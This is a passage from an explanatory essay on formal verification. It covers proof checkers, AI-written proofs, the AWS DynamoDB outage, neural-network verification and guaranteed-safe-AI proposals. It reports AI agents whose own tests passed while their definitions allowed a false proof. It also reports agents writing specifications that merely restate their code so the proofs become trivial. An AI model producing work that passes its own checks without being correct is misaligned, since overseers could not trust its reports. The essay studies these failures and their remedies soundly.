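Two checkers with different bugs should rarely accept the same accidental mistake. A dishonest author is harder to stop, because he can choose a proof that triggers both bugs, even if they would rarely appear by accident. A second checker still helps, since he has to find a usable bug in both. In one case, two expressions with the same *hash*, a short number that a program uses to stand for longer data, could cause several versions of Lean's official kernel to accept a false proof. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that checkers which rebuilt the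 relevant step themselves rejected the proof.

Users can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function that returned an empty string according to Lean's logic, but the whole original string when compiled. This contradiction made possible a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used an option that makes Lean trust its compiler, and the kernel was not at fault. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one.

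### What AI has done to the cost

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand. AI models are now much better at this work. The 2024 benchmark DafnyBench takes programs written in the language Dafny, removes the hints that a solver needs to verify them, and asks a model to restore the hints. The best original success rate was about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best newer model and about 96% for all the tested models combined.

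Writing both the program and its proof in Lean is harder. Models solved 27% of the Lean tasks in a benchmark for this that researchers released in September 2025. Yao reported 95.0% on a subset of these tasks, with library searches and repeated attempts allowed, so part of the improvement comes from the method. Yao considers the tasks nearly exhausted and asks for harder ones drawn from modern code.

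Most of these tasks involve small programs. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on whole software repositories and counts a repository only if the agent proves every specification in it. Partial scores can mislead, because an agent may prove the easy specifications while its code violates one it left unproved. Large existing projects also have their own proof methods. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) reported that two reasoning models recognised a theorem as part of seL4's proof but could not use the project's special proof command correctly, even after several rounds of error messages.

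Several large proofs have followed. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching, that extends to its machine code. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents an engine that translates JavaScript-like programs into machine code while they run. The engine is small, but such engines are notoriously hard to get right. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the largest proof, which AI agents completed in Lean in August 2026, following Andrew Wiles's 1995 argument.

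| Project | Time | Scale | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel | 102 days | 2,153 hours of agent work | 6,058 prompts, including design decisions |
| SafeJIT | Four weeks | 22 sub-agents, usually about six at a time | Guidance from one researcher |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million lines, 29,511 theorems | The one-line goal and occasional advice |

The xv6 project spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also rented several computers. Its agents processed 174 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of input, and subscriptions may cost less than the computing they use. The comparison with seL4's 20.5 person-years is also uneven, because seL4's team had to invent many of its methods. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that the cost fell by a factor of 20 to 40. The teams reported all these figures themselves.

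Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that two independent checkers, comparator and nanoda, accepted the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has a grant to formalise the theorem himself, reviewed the work and said that it rests on no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

lean-zip, a library for compressing data, has had a more practical test. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) says that the AI agent Claude Code contributed about 660 sessions of work to it over two months. The author of *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* then attacked it with automatically generated inputs. In 105 million runs, he found no memory errors in the application code. He did find a buffer overflow in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, and a way to make lean-zip stop working through a part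 that nobody had verified. Both lay outside the proofs, like most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found nine years earlier.

### Will specifications become the main cost?

If AI greatly reduces the work of writing proofs, writing the right specification may become the hardest part of verification. seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, and the proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. As a rough estimate, a 20- to 40-fold reduction would bring the proofs down to between three and seven person-months, raising specification from 3% of the combined work to roughly half.

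Proofs still take human effort. Most of the prompts in the xv6 project were short orders to finish some proof, but in the long ones the researchers told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected its choice. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the verification company Galois, similarly found that Claude could complete many difficult steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

The Fermat proof almost completely avoided the problem of specification. Its goal is one line long, mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means, and comparator confirmed that it matched the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library. Software rarely has such a goal. The main theorem about lean-zip, for example, is that compressing data and then decompressing them returns the original. This is useful, but two programs that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Requiring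 the compressed data to follow a standard file format would rule these out, as would testing them with another program that reads the format.

An agent that writes the code first can produce an even weaker specification by describing what the code does. Suppose it makes a mistake in the bitwise voter and writes

m = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (a AND c).

If it then specifies that the output must equal this formula, the proof is trivial, but the voter is wrong because it outputs 0 instead of 1 when a is 0 and the other two inputs are 1. Checking the voter against the original specification would have exposed the mistake. Hickey makes the same distinction, calling a specification written after the code "a description" and one written before it "a requirement". His project began with a written objective, which agents criticised and he clarified in an interview before anyone wrote code.

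Some empty specifications are easy to detect. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) lists checks for missing postconditions, postconditions that are always true, and commands that skip the proof. A more demanding check is to deliberately add mistakes to the code and see whether the proof still passes. Deleting a term from the correct voter, for example, would break a proof of the original specification. If the proof still passes after a change, either the change was harmless or the specification has a gap.

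The agents that wrote the code should not be the only ones to run such checks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified programs to check the answers of automatic solvers. In one case, an agent's tests all passed although its definitions allowed a false proof. In another, the verified checker could print the wrong verdict because of a mistake in the code that displayed the result. Independent reviews, comparisons between programs and deliberately introduced mistakes exposed the errors, which the agents' own checks had missed.

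Making proofs easier to produce can also improve specifications. To prove that the detailed design met the abstract specification, seL4's team had to make about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design, and about half of these changes corrected bugs. But a proof can only reveal conflicts between two descriptions. If the same person or model writes both with the same mistake about what the system is for, they may agree perfectly. seL4's developers therefore still test verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes the kernel they meant to build.

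## Where complexity defeats the methods

The original seL4 kernel had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Many of the services that people depend on have millions, spread over thousands of computers. Critics say that such systems are too complex to verify. This can mean that a system has too many states to explore, that a theorem rules out any general method of checking it, that its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, or that nobody has written down everything it must not do. Faster computers help only with the number of states, and only a little.

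### Too many states

A system of 300 components, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A model checker that explored a billion states a second would need more than 6 × 10⁷³ years to visit them all. Engineers call this problem *state explosion*. Each additional component doubles the number of states, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more components.

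Many of these states differ in ways that don't matter. Suppose the components are disks in a storage system that loses data when more than 20 have failed. If the disks are interchangeable, the engineer needs to track only how many have failed, which leaves 301 states. This simplification is called *abstraction*, and it is valid as long as every step the real system can take matches a step in the simplified model. If ten disks share a power supply, a model in which disks fail only one at a time omits the step in which all ten fail together.

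*Modular proof* divides the system instead. If the 300 components form 30 modules of ten, each module has 1,024 states. Checking the modules separately involves 30,720 states in total, though the checker must also allow for every input that neighbouring modules might send. The engineer proves that each module meets a guarantee, such as a limit on how many messages it sends, assuming only that its neighbours meet theirs. She then proves that the guarantees together imply the property she wants. To avoid circular reasoning, she can show that no module is ever the first to violate its guarantee.

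This fails if the modules affect one another in ways the promises don't describe. For example, two programs on seL4 can affect each other through a shared cache, which is why seL4's proofs don't cover timing leaks.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that verification is impossible in principle, citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input, or no output if it runs forever. One such property is returning a number no greater than 100 for every input. If some computable functions have a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its function has that property.

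The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Suppose that a checker for P existed, and that the function which never gives output is outside P, as in the example. (If it is inside, the same argument works for the functions outside P.) Let S be a program whose function is in P. To find out whether a program M stops on input i, we can write a new program that first runs M on i and then, if M stops, does whatever S does. The new program's function is in P exactly when M stops on i, so the checker would solve Turing's problem.

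The theorem therefore rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows a proof about a program that engineers have built to be provable. Suppose the last instruction in a motor controller's program replaces any speed above 100 with 100. If the rest of the program always finishes, the proof that the controller never commands a higher speed takes one line, however complicated the rest is. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that engineers can build an unlimited number of provable AI systems by combining proven parts in ways that preserve the proven property. The theorem also permits a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and abstract interpretation does much the same when it raises a false alarm.

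Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M states, and a checker with enough time could explore them all. In practice it would never finish, because of state explosion rather than undecidability.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The paper concludes that an AI system cannot be both fully general and verifiably safe over time, although engineers could verify one fixed, finite system. Like Rice's theorem, this result does not rule out proofs about particular programs. A designer could let a program install a new version only if a checker accepts a proof that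 the version preserves the safety property. The checker would reject some safe versions because nobody had found a proof for them, so the program would lose some freedom to change.

### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) tries to reach a stronger conclusion with a different argument. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits.

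Hasan treats a single decision by an AI system as a string x, which records the input, the output and the safety policy. The paper proves that, in any sound system of axioms and rules, and for any sufficiently large n, there is no proof that x both complies with the policy and has a complexity above n. If there were one, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found such a proof, then print x. That program would need only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so x would have a description shorter than n. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which is impossible in a sound system.

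The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision of high complexity. The theorem concerns proofs of the complexity of x, which a verifier does not need. Suppose the policy limits a vehicle's speed to 100, the input is a million random bits and the output is 50. The verifier can certify the decision by comparing 50 with 100. Compliance can be certified in this way for any policy that a program can check in finite time, since a record of the check serves as a proof. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof to each decision, which would fail for many complex decisions if the inference were right.

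### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow based his pessimism on accidents instead of theorems. In 1979, four failures coincided at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Three of them had happened before, and the other was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* says the operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the core melted.

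Perrow argues that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that meet two conditions. *Complex interaction* means failures can combine in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand, for instance because parts share a supply or sit close together. *Tight coupling* means steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so failures spread before anyone can intervene.

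| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interaction | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex interaction | University | Nuclear plant |

Dams can fail disastrously, but usually in ways that engineers understand. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but somebody can usually replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Perrow calls these accidents *normal* because they result from the structure of the system, however hard people try to prevent them. But he classes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable. His theory is hard to refute because it gives no accident rate, so a plant that runs safely for 50 years doesn't contradict it.

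Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and attributed their safety to constant training, learning from small mistakes and a concern for safety at every level. Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires central control, while complex interaction requires decisions by the people closest to the problem, and that an organisation can hardly have both. The Berkeley researchers found that carrier crews managed both by following the chain of command in quiet periods and letting whoever had the relevant skill decide in busy ones.

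Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared both theories with the record of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. Normal accident theory explained the record better, according to Perrow, who isn't neutral because he proposed the theory. Supporters of the other theory can answer that none of those weapons has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. But decades without a catastrophe are too short a record to show that the rate is extremely low, just as a flight computer's test record is too short, and the near misses suggest that luck helped.

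### When extra safeguards backfire

Sagan also argued that redundancy can make a system more dangerous. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* concerns proposals made after the attacks of September 2001 to post more guards at American nuclear sites. An extra guard is one more person who might help a thief. Guards may also pay less attention if they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder, and people who feel well protected may take more risks.

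Suppose that each guard independently misses one intruder in ten and has a one in a thousand chance of being an accomplice. With k guards, an attempt succeeds with a probability of about

0.1^k + 0.001k.

The chance of a security failure is 10.1% with one guard, 1.2% with two and 0.4% with three, but it rises to 0.41% with four and 0.5% with five. The harm is greater if guards become inattentive because they rely on one another. If three guards each miss half of all intruders for this reason, 12.5% get past all three, more than would get past one attentive guard.

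Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a generic security system and finds support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the danger that adding guards creates shared failures. The simulation shows only that these effects follow from its assumptions, and it doesn't measure how large they are at a real site.

Engineers may check a part less carefully if they expect another team's monitor to catch its mistakes. The logic that manages spare parts also adds interactions, some of which can make healthy computers disagree. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow similarly argues that precautions can create new kinds of accident, and points out that a test of a safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

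### Requirements nobody wrote down

Proofs and tests can reveal a violation only if somebody has recognised the behaviour as wrong. The list of things a railway signal must not do is fairly short, but nobody could finish the list for a delivery robot on a public street, which would include blocking a fire exit, frightening a horse and following a child home. Hazard analysis can add to the list but can't show that it is complete.

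The same problem occurs in data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, designed its customer support site to bypass a system that holds account information whenever that system failed to respond. During an outage in October 2025, the system responded with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes this as a side effect of a much larger failure.

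### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The trouble began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through DNS, which converts names into the numerical addresses of computers. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, a program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans listing DynamoDB's addresses, and another program, the Enactor, put them into effect. Three copies of the Enactor ran in separate groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

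The AWS engineer Craig Howard gave further details in a talk, which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, presents as an automatic transcript. On the night of 19 October, events took this course:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and began to apply it.
2. It repeatedly failed to get a lock that let only one Enactor at a time change an address. After each failure it waited before trying again, and it fell far behind.
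3. The Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor applied one of them everywhere, then started a clean-up to delete very old plans.
4. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main address.
5. The clean-up deleted this old plan, which was now in use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the directory stopped returning any addresses for DynamoDB.
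6. The Enactors could not repair the damage. Each update also had to save the current plan in case anyone wanted to return to it, and there was no current plan to save.

Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m., but the failure had spread. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them. It tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. When new servers started, their network settings arrived late. Automatic health checks then failed even on healthy equipment and took working capacity out of service. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

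AWS describes the three Enactors as fully independent, and a power cut in one data centre would have left the others running. But they followed the same procedure and wrote to the same records, so one could undo another's work. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that interacted, all meant to improve reliability: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the rule that an update must succeed completely or not at all, and the saved plan.

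The outage fits Perrow's two conditions well, though not every part of the system was tightly coupled. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies.

### Which methods could have caught it

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the flaw. Howard said that a test might run a million times without producing this sequence of events. Adding more Enactors would have increased competition for the lock, and separately written ones would still have had the flaw if they followed the same procedure. Fault injection could have revealed the flaw if a tester had thought to pause an Enactor for a long time between its check and its update. Analysts using STPA ask what happens when a command comes too late, which is the right question here, but they would have had to ask it about this particular command.

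Model checking easily finds the race condition behind the AWS outage. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modeled one Planner and two Enactors, and the checker found a counterexample after storing only 23,201 states. In the counterexample, the faster Enactor applied plan 4 and deleted plans 1 and 2. The slower one then applied plan 3, and the faster one resumed its clean-up and deleted plan 3 too.

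The result depends on how the model abstracts the system. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a first version of the model that treated all of an Enactor's work as one uninterrupted step, so the conflict could not occur. Splitting the work into separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up exposed the conflict.

Both models came after the outage, when everyone knew where to look. Younas wrote the simplest version of the requirement, that nothing may delete the plan in use, only after rereading AWS's report. An engineer could still plausibly have written that requirement before the outage.

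AWS had formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but not of this one. Its engineers built one after the outage with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, and found that the original design was correct. Later changes to the code had introduced the flaw. A proof of the original design would not have prevented the outage unless engineers had checked each later change against that design. Amazon Q then compared the model with the production code and found the important differences, along with some that were only simplifications in the model.

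A simple monitor might have been the easiest protection to add. It could have blocked any change that deleted the plan in use or left DynamoDB without addresses, whatever the cause. But it would have had to check and make each change in one uninterrupted step, or its check could have gone out of date, as the slow Enactor's did.

### Making systems easier to check

One response to complexity is to make the critical part smaller, as the designers of seL4 and simple fallback controllers did. For example, the few instructions that protect DynamoDB's addresses are much easier to verify than everything that goes into a plan.

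Another approach is to partition the system strictly, so that a failure in one part can't reach the rest. AWS is dividing DynamoDB into *cells*, each with its own DNS name and its own system for managing it, so one bad update should affect only some customers. The cells will still share the list that directs customers to them, along with any design fault in the software. Installing changes in stages helps with such faults. AWS did this with its repair, installing it in one region on 24 October and finishing the others by the 28th.

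Designers can also loosen the coupling. If the Planner stops, for example, the Enactors receive no new plans and the old addresses stay in use, which causes a delay instead of an error. Howard suggested sending routine changes through a slow channel and keeping a fast one for emergencies. The Planner would then have produced fewer plans, and he believes the flaw would never have surfaced. But an emergency channel that engineers rarely use may not work when they need it. AWS is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail.

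Some functions may remain impossible to check, and designers can refuse to include them. Melo and colleagues would require every AI system to stop within a fixed number of steps, because nobody can judge an output that the system may never produce. Perrow would abandon some technologies and scale back others. Such restraint has drawbacks, and he notes that Canada's reactors are reportedly safer than American ones but far less efficient. AWS temporarily gave up a function when it switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide within six hours of the failure, before its engineers knew exactly what had gone wrong. DynamoDB ran without automatic address updates for days while they repaired and checked the software.

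## What can be proved about an AI system

When AWS's engineers looked for the flaw behind the DynamoDB outage, they could compare the code with a design that people had written. A neural network has no such design. Training sets its behaviour by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called *parameters*, and nobody decides what each one is for. But once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove things about it.

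### A proof about two neurons

The basic unit of many networks is a *neuron* that multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose a network with two such neurons, h₁ and h₂, takes two sensor readings and calculates y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂.

The sensors read 1.0 and 0.5, each accurate to within 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. An engineer wants to prove that y is at least 0.7 for every combination in those ranges.

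Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of abstract interpretation, gives x₁ + x₂ a range of 1.3 to 1.7 and x₁ − x₂ a range of 0.3 to 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so the neurons pass them on unchanged. This gives y a lower bound of 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. The proof fails because the lower bound is too low.

In fact y can never be 0.6. For h₁ to be 1.3, x₁ must be 0.9, but for h₂ to be 0.7, x₁ must be 1.1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated, just as it did the fuel in the aircraft's two tanks. An analyser that keeps the symbols finds

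y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂,

which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so y is always at least 0.7.

Tracking such relationships takes so much computation that people verifying large networks may have to use simpler analyses that can't prove what they want, as Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues note in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that crude ranges can lead to "stupid mistakes", although the method works well in practice.

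### When a neuron may be on or off

The symbols cancelled because both neurons were certain to be positive. Suppose instead that x₂ can be anything from 0.4 to 3.0. Now x₁ − x₂ lies between −2.1 and 0.7, so h₂ may be either zero or positive. The analyser can replace h₂ with a straight line that is never below it in this range:

h₂ ≤ 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + 0.525.

Substituting this into the formula for y gives y ≥ 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ − 0.525, which can be as low as 0.65. The proof fails again, this time because the line is only an approximation.

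*Branch and bound* deals with this by splitting the problem:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.3.

Both cases meet the requirement, so the proof is complete. If either had failed, the program would have split it again, at another neuron or by dividing an input's range. The program keeps splitting cases until it has proved every one, found a counterexample or run out of time.

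An *exact solver* treats every uncertain neuron as a choice between two cases, and always gives the right answer if it finishes. But 300 uncertain neurons give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, as many as in the 300-component system that was too large for the model checker. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually *sound but incomplete*, which means that whatever they prove is true, but they may fail to prove some true statements.

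### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition that the outputs must meet and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

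| Network | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
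| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much the methods have improved. When researchers first verified them, checking a single property could take days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026 three programs completed all 186 checks, taking no more than about two minutes on each.

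A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, though some of them involved changes to only a single pixel. It proved only 123 of 200 for vision transformers with about 1,800 times fewer parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than simple neurons. Another program, ACT, reported proving all 200. Nobody found a counterexample, but the test's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose false proofs.

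The overall figure of 94% is also somewhat inflated. Almost a third of the problems involved the tiny sentence filters, and a set of problems entered the main track only if at least half the competing teams voted for it.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim to have proved something is harder to check. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

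### The distance to a language model

The largest language models are far too large for these methods. Singh and colleagues analyzed a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. In their tests, the largest network that earlier programs of the same type finished analyzing had about 968,000. But such an analysis only produces bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything useful. Some openly available language models have 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16, and the leading companies generally don't publish the sizes of their models.

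Engineers can describe slight changes to an image as a range of brightness for each pixel, but there is no similar range for sentences with the same meaning. For the sentence filters in the competition, designers turned each sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space and drew a box around them. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and an unusual paraphrase may fall outside the box.

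*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers still lack an adequate mathematical model of words and changes in meaning. It also finds no provable guarantees for the usual methods of training models to behave well, but it predicts that researchers will be able to verify some individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method meant to show that small changes to the numbers representing a text would not change the next word predicted by GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The method estimates part of its error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 2 eliminated false verdicts in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but it lowered the share of cases verified at one size of change from 54% to 40%. The factor was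 chosen because it worked in tests, so it provides weaker support than a proof would.

Another approach is to analyze one prompt at a time instead of a range of inputs. A language model writes its answer in short pieces, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explores the possible answers as a branching tree. The program always extends the most probable unfinished answer, and it applies a fixed check to each complete one.

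Suppose the program has found passing answers with a total probability of 0.70 and failing answers with a total probability of 0.05. The other 0.25 belongs to unfinished answers, so the chance that the model's answer passes is certainly between 0.70 and 0.95. Further exploration narrows the range. In tests on open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling.

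These bounds are rigorous, but each covers only one prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten pieces, so Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts to make wider claims, which are therefore statistical. Their bounds also depend on the check, which may be as simple as searching for certain words, so an answer can pass it and still be harmful.

### Why robustness is not good behaviour

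Many of the properties in the competition concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one input don't change the network's answer. This matters because attackers can sometimes make a network misread a road sign by altering it slightly. But a perfectly robust network can still be wrong. It might answer "cat" to every picture, or give the same wrong answer to a picture and to every picture close to it.

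Even when the system's answer for the original input is correct, the proof covers only inputs very close to it. In the test with vision transformers, each colour value could change by one step on a scale of 256. A photograph of the same object taken from a metre to the left would almost certainly fall outside that range. One of the competition's image classifiers, specially trained for robustness, labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but a verifier could prove it both correct and robust on only 66.0%.

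Some of the competition's other properties are closer to good behaviour. For example, in 12 problems, programs had to determine whether a small control system with two to six variables would stay within safe limits from every starting state in a given region. Several programs settled all 12, proving six properties and refuting six. They could do this because each problem included equations for how the system moves in response to the controller.

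### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this idea to powerful AI. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a family of approaches with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
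- A *verifier* provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI system designs a controller to keep the frequency of an electricity grid close to 50 hertz. According to the world model, the controller halves any deviation each second, after which changes in supply and demand shift the frequency by at most 0.2 hertz. The specification is that the deviation must never exceed 0.5 hertz. If it is at most 0.5 now, then a second later it is at most

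0.5/2 + 0.2 = 0.45.

A grid that starts within the limit therefore stays within it forever. The argument works like a loop invariant, and it holds regardless of how the AI system came up with the controller.

An argument like this can serve as a *certificate*, something short that establishes a property. Ammann's research plan *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) proposes that AI search for certificates and a small trusted program check them. Only the controller the AI system proposes then has to be analysed, not the system's own billions of parameters. Undecidability is not an obstacle, because the checker can reject any proposal that lacks a proof.

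With a proof, all the difficulty lies in getting the world model and the specification right. If a power station fails and the frequency shifts by 0.3 hertz in one second, the deviation can reach 0.55 hertz. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply because the grid is outside the range it covers.

### Can anyone model people or biology?

Critics of the proposal have mainly attacked the world model. The software engineer Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs can establish facts about symbols, but at best about rough approximations of the physical world. There are fairly good equations for electrical grids, but nobody has comparable ones for how a new molecule will affect the human body or how a population will respond to a persuasive message, and these are among the ways powerful AI might do the most harm.

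Proponents reply that a guarantee is always relative to a model, as it is for a bridge or a reactor, and that a model can be useful without being complete and can include its own uncertainty. Ammann's plan calls for models that can represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. It also calls for a monitor that checks whether new observations still agree with the model, and for controllers with a verified backup, much like the Simplex architecture.

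This works well for the grid, where engineers can assume larger disturbances than they expect and a frequency meter will quickly show when the assumption fails. It works less well for biology. If we know only that a molecule will kill between zero and 10% of the people exposed to it, no verifier can prove that it will kill fewer than one in a million. The verifier would have to reject the molecule, along with most others that might be useful. Monitoring also helps little if an epidemic is the first evidence that the model is wrong.

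### Can anyone define harm?

The grid's specification fits in one sentence because engineers have agreed on what a safe frequency is. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to substitute a criterion that a program can check. A chemistry lesson may help a student and a poisoner equally, and nothing in the text identifies which of them is reading it.

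Ammann suggests limiting how much a system can raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the system for deaths that would have occurred anyway, but somebody still has to list the harmful outcomes, and the world model has to predict what happens in both cases. Her plan also includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks and combine their preferences. That could make a specification more legitimate and catch some omissions but, like hazard analysis, it can't show that the list is complete.

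The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks, such as balancing a power grid, where a few measurable quantities capture most of what can go wrong. Nobody has produced a specification that comes close to doing this for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

### Will the physical assumptions hold?

Dickson also objects that a proof about a device applies only if the device matches its description, so somebody must keep checking that it does. Components wear out, people tamper with them, and effects like Rowhammer can corrupt memory.

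Designers can include some of these failures in the model. For instance, they can assume that up to one sensor in four may give false readings, or that an attacker controls the network. The proof then covers those cases, but each added failure makes the proof harder to find, and the model still omits failures that nobody thought of.

The chance that the world model omits something important limits the guarantee. Suppose a proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a hundred that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Unless other safeguards help, the proof only supports a claim that the chance of disaster is at most about one in a hundred. Improving that figure requires better evidence about the model, which has to come from experiments and experience, because a stronger proof would hardly change it.

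### What happened to ARIA's programme

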